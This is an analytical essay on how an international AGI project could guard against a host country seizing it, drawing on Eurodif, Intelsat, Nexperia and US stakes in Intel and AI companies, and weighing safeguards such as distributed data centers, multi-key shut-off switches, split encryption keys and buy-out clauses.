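Saudi Arabia and Venezuela took oil fields on their own territory. Iran's experience with Eurodif shows what a share can be worth when the asset is in another country. Several European countries set up Eurodif in 1973 to build a uranium enrichment plant in southern France. Enrichment turns natural uranium into fuel that most power reactors can use. Sweden dropped out, and in 1975 Iran took its place, gaining an indirect 10% share through a company it owned jointly with France's nuclear industry. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards construction in return for the right to buy 10% of the plant's output.

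The Shah's government planned to build many power reactors and wanted a secure supply of fuel for them. It could never have seized the plant, so a takeover was not its motive.

Production began in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power at first. It canceled the fuel contract, stopped its payments and asked for its loan back. When it revived the nuclear program and demanded its share of the uranium, France refused. The two countries did not settle the dispute until the end of 1991, by which time France had agreed to repay about $1.6 billion in all. American consumer prices were then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so Iran got back less purchasing power than it had lent. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

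Iran was a part-owner of Eurodif, a lender and a customer with a contract, but it received no fuel once France decided not to deliver. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case is an imperfect test of whether such ties secure supply, because Iran had canceled the contract first. Still, a country that joined an AI project but hosted none of its computers would be in a similar position. If its relations with the host broke down, it might recover some of its money after a long dispute, but not the use of the AI.

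The members of Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought modeled its AI plan, also had little to seize, because the most valuable assets were in orbit. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 (Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%.

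Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the Americans' own, so the Americans had to win over at least some of the Europeans. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established for the purpose, managed the network. In return for their capital, the members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data. They also had the right to own the ground stations in their own countries.

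Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, it could reach every continent by 1969, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The American share shrank despite this success, whereas on Kogut's account a leading partner might have responded by trying to buy out the others. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

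The Americans had expected this. In 1964 they wanted a quick deal on favorable terms, and promised in exchange to negotiate permanent agreements later. The other founders were in a weak position. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized their technology wasn't good enough. The promise let the junior members join on poor terms and ask for better ones once the network was running. So they held the most option-like right in Intelsat, and used it to gain influence over a project they could not take over.

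A member that withdrew from Intelsat was entitled to payment for its share, based on the book value of the assets, but could not take a satellite. Hadshar's history mentions no government that tried to seize any part of the system. A country would have gained nothing by seizing its ground station, which was already under national control and was useless without the satellites.

Only the United States could have taken over the whole network, through its power over COMSAT. But it had started the project partly to win friends in developing countries during the Cold War, and a takeover would have defeated that purpose.

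Members could also build their own systems under a procedure in the 1973 agreements, and by the 1980s Intelsat was competing with regional networks such as Eutelsat and Arabsat. Building a separate system resembles the option to join a project, learn from it and leave, although European countries could also learn from their own space programs. Competition from these networks and from fiber-optic cables was one reason Intelsat was privatized in 2001.

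Intelsat's peaceful history is only weak evidence that governments would not interfere with an AI project. A data center is on some country's territory and can run without the rest of the project, at least for a while, whereas a ground station is useless by itself.

### The Netherlands and Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese group Wingtech bought it in 2018. Nexperia was not a joint venture, and the Dutch state owned none of it, but the case shows what may happen when a host government takes control of a company with assets in more than one country.

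On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act over the chipmaker Nexperia. No minister had used this 1952 emergency law before. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), he could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European enterprise or Europe's supply of chips. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the order also barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, activities and staff for one year. The government took no shares, and ordinary production continued.

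In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), the Dutch government said it had acted because of Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech and whom it accused of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reports that American officials had warned that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed.

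The Dutch government acted because it feared that Nexperia's most important technology would soon be out of reach, much as the holder of an option may have to use it before it expires. This was quite different from the market growth in Kogut's study, since Nexperia hadn't suddenly become more valuable.

Individual board members separately asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to intervene. It suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares with a trustee. As Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* explains, Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

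China retaliated within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars and that Mercedes-Benz was among the carmakers looking for other suppliers. China lifted the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October. On 19 November, 50 days after invoking the law, the Dutch minister suspended the order. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *Government intervention* that Nexperia must still inform the minister of transfers.

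The company had meanwhile begun to split in two. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to the Chinese factory, and accused local managers of ignoring its instructions. The Chinese business set up its own systems and found Chinese suppliers. Ren (2026), in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*, an article on a Chinese state website, quotes the chief executive of the Chinese business as saying that it now makes almost all of its chips with local supplies. The switch took less than 11 months. The website's publishers have good reason to flatter the company, but the Chinese business is evidently still operating.

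The split was expensive for the Dutch side. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, including important plants for the final stages of chipmaking. The one-off losses for 2025 exceeded half of that year's revenue. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost.

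The two sides are now fighting in the courts of both countries. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan, along with Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese companies. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from its owner, Wingtech, and three other defendants.

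On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials it had put in charge of Nexperia could look for new investors. It also ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech puts the possible fines at up to €300 million. Wingtech says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest, which it called "expropriation". The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or divide Nexperia, and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership.

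Wingtech will appeal and insists that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). It has also said it could claim compensation under an investment treaty, so the final cost to the Dutch state is still unknown.

Since September 2025, Nexperia has split into two parts. The Dutch courts control the headquarters and the European business, and Wingtech controls the Chinese plants. An international AI project with data centers in several countries could break up in the same way. If one host seized the computers on its territory, the others might take control of theirs, leaving the first host with much less than the whole project. A breakup might damage an AI project more than it damaged Nexperia. The Chinese plants make simple chips and could find replacement suppliers at home, but this would be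 far harder for a data center that needed the newest AI chips.

The Dutch intervention was rare, but other European governments have taken similar steps. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Germany and Poland took over gas companies linked to Russia's Gazprom. Guriev and colleagues found that governments with strong checks on their power nationalize less often, but these cases suggest that such governments will still take control when they see a threat to national security or essential supplies.

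### American shares in Intel and in AI companies

The US government holds some literal options. In August 2025, it agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, at $20.47 a share. The $8.9 billion price came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, giving the government a paper gain of nearly $1.9 billion. The shares rose more than a fifth in one day that September, after the AI chipmaker Nvidia said it would invest $5 billion in Intel.

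The government also received five-year warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own shares. They let the government buy roughly another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At a market price of $24.80, the government would gain $4.80 on each of about 240 million shares, or around $1.2 billion.

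The government can use the warrants only if Intel gives up control of the foundry. A rise in the share price, the usual reason to use an option, isn't enough. The warrants work mainly as a penalty. If Intel sold the foundry, the government could buy cheap new shares at the other shareholders' expense, which gives Intel a reason to keep it. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said soon after the deal that he expected the warrants to expire worthless.

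If the US government used its warrants, it would own about 15% of Intel, which would not bring it close to control. It also agreed to take no seat on the board and to vote with the directors on most matters. The warrants are therefore not evidence of a planned takeover.

The US government has continued to exchange grants for shares. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department agreed in May 2026 to give about $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing. GlobalFoundries will reportedly give the government about 1% of its shares.

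In June, President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in leading AI companies. Deutscher reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and a fund would let American households share in the profits of AI companies. By early July, Altman was suggesting that the leading companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% government stake.

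A donated share of 5% would cost the government nothing and give it very little control. It would also hardly affect the payoff from a later takeover, because by seizing the company the government would give up a claim to only 5% of the profits. These terms fit the official explanation well, which is that the share provides a dividend for the public. Half of the shares, by contrast, could bring the government close to control from the first day, leaving it little more control to gain by waiting.

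Deutscher's account of the OpenAI plan does not mention a board seat, a copy of the model weights or a right to buy more shares at a fixed price, though officials were still working out the details.

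## Whether a treaty could remove the option to take over an AI project

A treaty can't remove a host's physical power over buildings on its own territory, but it can make the host less willing to use that power by leaving less to seize, increasing what the host would lose from a seizure, or giving it less time to act.

The United States is the hardest case, because under Forethought's plan it would host half of the project's computing. In the earlier example, a host that owned 52% of a $160 billion project lost $1.2 billion by seizing it, because the seizure destroyed 30% of the project's value and brought $30 billion of retaliation. The United States would therefore seize that project only if it valued sole control, apart from any financial return, at more than $1.2 billion. That is a very low barrier for a government that expects AI to decide a war. The table shows how different safeguards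 would raise it, again using invented numbers, in billions of dollars.

| Safeguard | What sole control must be worth before a seizure pays |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Half of the project is abroad | 57.2 |
| The host pays full market value for the other shares | 78 |
| Switches or encryption destroy 90% of what the host seizes | 97.2 |
| Half is abroad, and switches or encryption destroy 90% of the rest | 105.2 |

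If half of the project is abroad and the other founders can still use their half, the United States doesn't get sole control, a further effect that the table leaves out.

### What the votes cover

The central idea of the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave the rest to the United States. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it would win every ordinary vote and have less reason to seize the project. Some decisions would need two thirds of the votes, including deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that does the work and amending the treaty.

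In Forethought's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition. The United States could then get the extra 14.7% it needs from countries that buy shares later, without any other founder's agreement. Companies and individuals may also buy shares, but they get no votes. If they bought the entire 23% on sale and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty.

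Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision. The draft doesn't stop a member from voting on its own conduct, so the United States could veto any penalty for seizing the data centers. The other members could still punish a smaller host if the United States agreed.

### Data centers, switches and encrypted weights

Spreading the data centers works only if each part can run without the others. It would also be more expensive if, as Forethought expects, electricity is cheaper and new supply easier to build in the United States than in most other founding countries. Bostrom would also put some of an AI company's data centers and model weights abroad, as far as security allows, so that the host countries could seize them if the United States broke its promises. That threat works only if the host countries would be willing to confront the United States, and some of them depend on it for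 their defense.

Forethought also wants shut-off switches that the leaders of every founding member can use. It doesn't specify whether one government could stop the project alone. If so, each of the eight smaller founders could demand concessions for leaving the machines on, much as Fiat profited from its put option.

Bostrom's version avoids this by requiring several governments to act together. Suppose nine foreign countries each hold a cryptographic key and send a signed message to the American data centers every week. The machines run as long as at least four messages arrive, so six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop them. The host could block an ordinary off switch by cutting the cable that carries its signal, but under this arrangement cutting the cable would stop the machines.

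The host could still try to alter the machines so that they no longer needed the messages. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how someone is using the chip, or refuse to run without a current license. They warn that, at least at first, nobody should treat the casing as tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access to the chip. They therefore propose keeping a register of chips and inspecting a random sample for damage. These checks depend on the host's cooperation. A host that had openly seized a data center would refuse inspections, leaving only the chips' built-in lock to stop it from using them.

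Inspection is also better at catching large frauds than small ones. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand finished chips would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. By the same arithmetic, the chance of catching a single compromised chip would be 0.1%, and they note that one may be enough to steal a model.

The members would also have to trust the lock. An American design might contain a hidden way around it, and a foreign one might let another government shut down American chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of countries could each make a processor for every chip, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. In their illustration, this raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. On $500 billion of chips, that would be an extra $25 billion.

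The United States might refuse switches altogether. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of Forethought's plan on a discussion forum, acknowledges this in a footnote and offers a milder alternative. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time. A founder's threat to do so is believable once a host has seized its chips, because it has already lost them. But if ownership followed the founders' shares, the other eight founders would own only 15 of every 67 chips, and the United States would own the rest, more than three quarters.

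As its remaining technical safeguard, Forethought would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could open them unless six of the nine agreed. The same forum copy suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which encodes a number as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis. For example, to let any two of three people recover the number 7, one could take the line y = 7 + 3x and give each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the axis at 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the number, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. For the nine founders, the number would be the key to the weights, and it would take six points to determine the curve.

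This would stop a host from running a seized stored copy, but a model has to be unlocked while it is in use. If the founders have agreed to run the model in an American data center, the weights are in use there when the seizure happens. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers a related design in which chips encrypt the weights during training and several parties must approve their release. It warns that such locks can delay or control a model's release but don't prevent misuse inside the organization that trained it. A host might care most about that internal use, since it could use the model to help build a better one.

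Six of the eight smaller founders could use their keys to open the weights without the United States, even though it could veto the decision under the treaty. Washington might reasonably see this as giving its allies an option to take the model.

Belfield considers almost the opposite arrangement, in which the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member state. Members would then keep a working model if the host cut them off, and the host could not gain a monopoly by seizing the data centers. But thieves could steal the weights from many more places, and the members' copies would soon fall behind the host's newer models. A reader of Hadshar's study of Intelsat objected that any multinational project would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project a bad idea. Dividing the key answers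 part of this objection, but engineers could still spread what they know.

### A treaty with an end date

Forethought's treaty is temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the time limit by arguing that the first project to build AGI might effectively become a world government, and that people will design a better one after more thought and with help from the AI. For the smaller members, the deadline works much like the promise of renegotiation that Intelsat's junior members obtained.

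That promise suited the United States in the 1960s because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Hadshar notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence over AI if its lead is growing.

A date for renegotiation can also give the host a reason to seize the project before then. Suppose the United States expects the talks to cut its share of the profits from 52% to 40%. If it seizes the project first, it gives up only a 40% share of future profits. In the example without safeguards, it would then gain $18 billion from the seizure instead of losing $1.2 billion.

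The members may disagree about when the five years begin. The draft would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether the project has built AGI. It doesn't specify who appoints the committee, and the appointment isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose the committee with its 52%. The talks would have to finish by 2033 if the committee recognized AGI in 2028, but the interim terms could last until 2045 if it kept postponing that decision.

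Microsoft and OpenAI have already had trouble with a similar clause. In October 2025, they announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI arrived, and that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that the companies later changed these terms without publicly explaining why, and calls the arrangement unstable. A calendar date is much harder to dispute, but nobody knows which date would be right.

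Five years may also be too long, because one member could gain a decisive advantage over the others in that time. That member would have little need to renegotiate, and Hadshar leaves open whether any mechanism could hold it to its commitments.

### A host that promises not to nationalize

Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and ask the host government to give up some of its powers in advance. In the fullest version of his model, the American government would commit not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. People and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Overseas holding companies might own some of the intellectual property.

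In a later version of the paper, Bostrom argues that American property law would protect foreign owners better than a treaty. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law, and the other countries have no remedy in those courts. An informal agreement is even weaker. The United States shut Britain out of atomic work after the Second World War, despite a 1944 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to continue full cooperation unless both countries agreed to end it.

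Bostrom's best-known example of a broken treaty looks a lot like exercising an option. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Sioux exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota. Prospectors then found gold, and the army seized the land in 1876–77. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal and awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land.

Ordinary laws can't override the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes property. The amendment also protects foreign shareholders, who can sue in American courts. The government would still have the option to take over the project, but at a price close to market value. In the table, full payment raises the barrier from $1.2 billion to $78 billion. However, the Sioux award came more than a century after the seizure, and Bostrom acknowledges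 other exceptions. In 1935, for example, the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the government's cancellation of promises to pay in gold.

A government can also gain control without taking anyone's shares. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might effectively ban large training runs elsewhere by reserving most of the country's advanced chips for its own project. Lawyers dispute whether it could do this without Congress or the courts. Bostrom's model also leaves the host free to regulate the company or even halt its work, so it wouldn't rule out an order like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026.

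Forethought doubts that an AGI company would stay independent for long. It expects the government to step in once the company becomes powerful and hastily create a national project without foreign partners. It also argues that company boards weren't designed to exercise political power. Bostrom replies in effect that an intergovernmental project would be slow to set up, need large sums of public money and rest on untested rules. Forethought has since moved somewhat toward his view. In the forum copy of its plan, it says it has growing doubts about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe, and it doesn't currently plan to develop the idea further.

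Another reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that property rights are weaker and the Communist Party interferes more in China, the country most likely to produce a leading AGI company after the United States. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version of his model less likely but no less desirable. But a foreign government deciding whether to buy shares needs to know how likely the host country is to keep its word.

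Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected to the windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view have made a catastrophe more likely. He says he turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he feared adding to the danger from AI. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under existing rules, although governments could raise taxes on the largest gains, such as by an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. He accepted that rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation. Resentment of such windfalls could make it popular to break a promise not to nationalize a company, and that resentment would be strongest when the company was worth most.

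### Putting a price on a takeover

A treaty could give a host the right to buy out its partners at a set price, as some joint-venture contracts do for firms. Neither Forethought nor Bostrom proposes this, so the calculation below only extends the earlier example.

In the good case, when the project was worth $160 billion, a host with a 40% share gained $18 billion by seizing it, and its partners lost a stake worth $96 billion. Suppose the treaty lets the host buy that stake for $60 billion, its value at the start. Suppose also that nobody retaliates against a lawful purchase, and that an orderly handover destroys only 10% of the project's value. The host then pays $60 billion and owns a project worth $144 billion instead of a share worth $64 billion. It gains $20 billion, slightly more than by seizing the project.

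If the treaty instead set the price at the full $96 billion, the host would lose $16 billion by buying. It would ignore the clause and seize the project. A company can't do this, because a court would stop it, but a host controls the police who would have to enforce the ruling. The most it would willingly pay is

(extra fraction destroyed by a seizure) × V + R

where V is the project's value and R is the cost of retaliation. Here that is 20% of $160 billion plus $30 billion, or $62 billion, about 65% of what the stake is worth. If the project were worth $1,000 billion, the limit would be $230 billion for a stake worth $600 billion, or 38%. A fair price is therefore least likely to hold when the project has succeeded most.

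The table compares what the partners' stake is worth to them, in billions of dollars, with and without the clause.

| What the host does in the good case | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the project alone | 96 | 24 | 60 |
| Buys for 60 | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| Seizes | 0 | 24 | 12 |

The clause makes the partners more willing to join only if they think the chance of a seizure in the good case is above 37.5%. If they think the chance is lower, they would be agreeing to sell at a low price to a host that probably would not have seized the project. Partners who trust the host should therefore refuse the clause, and a host that asks for one may lose their trust.

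Other safeguards let the partners charge more. Each additional $10 billion of expected retaliation adds $10 billion to what the host will pay, up to $80 billion, the price at which it gains nothing by buying. The partners can also sell things a host can't seize, such as continued supplies of chips or their own copies of the weights. If being the only country with the model were worth $50 billion to the host, and only a purchase could achieve that, the host would pay up to $112 billion, more than the market value. But nobody could verify that the partners had deleted every copy. And a country that joined because it feared exclusion might not sell its access at any price.

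A notice period would give the partners time to bring engineers home and secure their own copies of the model before a takeover. The host would therefore prefer to give no notice, or to argue that it already had. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and announced in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Other governments disputed this, but North Korea went on to test a bomb. Chip licenses that expire could make notice harder to avoid. If the partners renewed them every week, a host that seized the data centers without warning would have at most a week of normal use before it had to break the locks on the chips. Shorter licenses would leave it less time but make it more likely that a technical fault would stop the project.

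Paid exit is a put option that lets a member leave and recover some of its money. It could persuade a small country to join by limiting its loss. If New Zealand paid $20 billion and could leave with $15 billion, it would risk only $5 billion. However, the project may have already spent the money on a training run, and it could not repay many members if they all left after the same bad news. A departing member would also take home what its engineers had learned, so a treaty could let the project withhold part of the refund for several years and pay it only if the country hadn't started a rival project.

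A host that seized the project would already have broken the treaty, so it might not pay the refund it owed. The members could instead require every host to deposit money in another country at the start, and to forfeit it if the host seized the project. A $20 billion deposit would deter a host as much as $20 billion of retaliation, and the partners could collect it without winning a lawsuit in the host's courts. The Netherlands or South Korea could make such a deposit in New York, but it is harder to think of a country that would refuse to return $20 billion to the United States after a US seizure.
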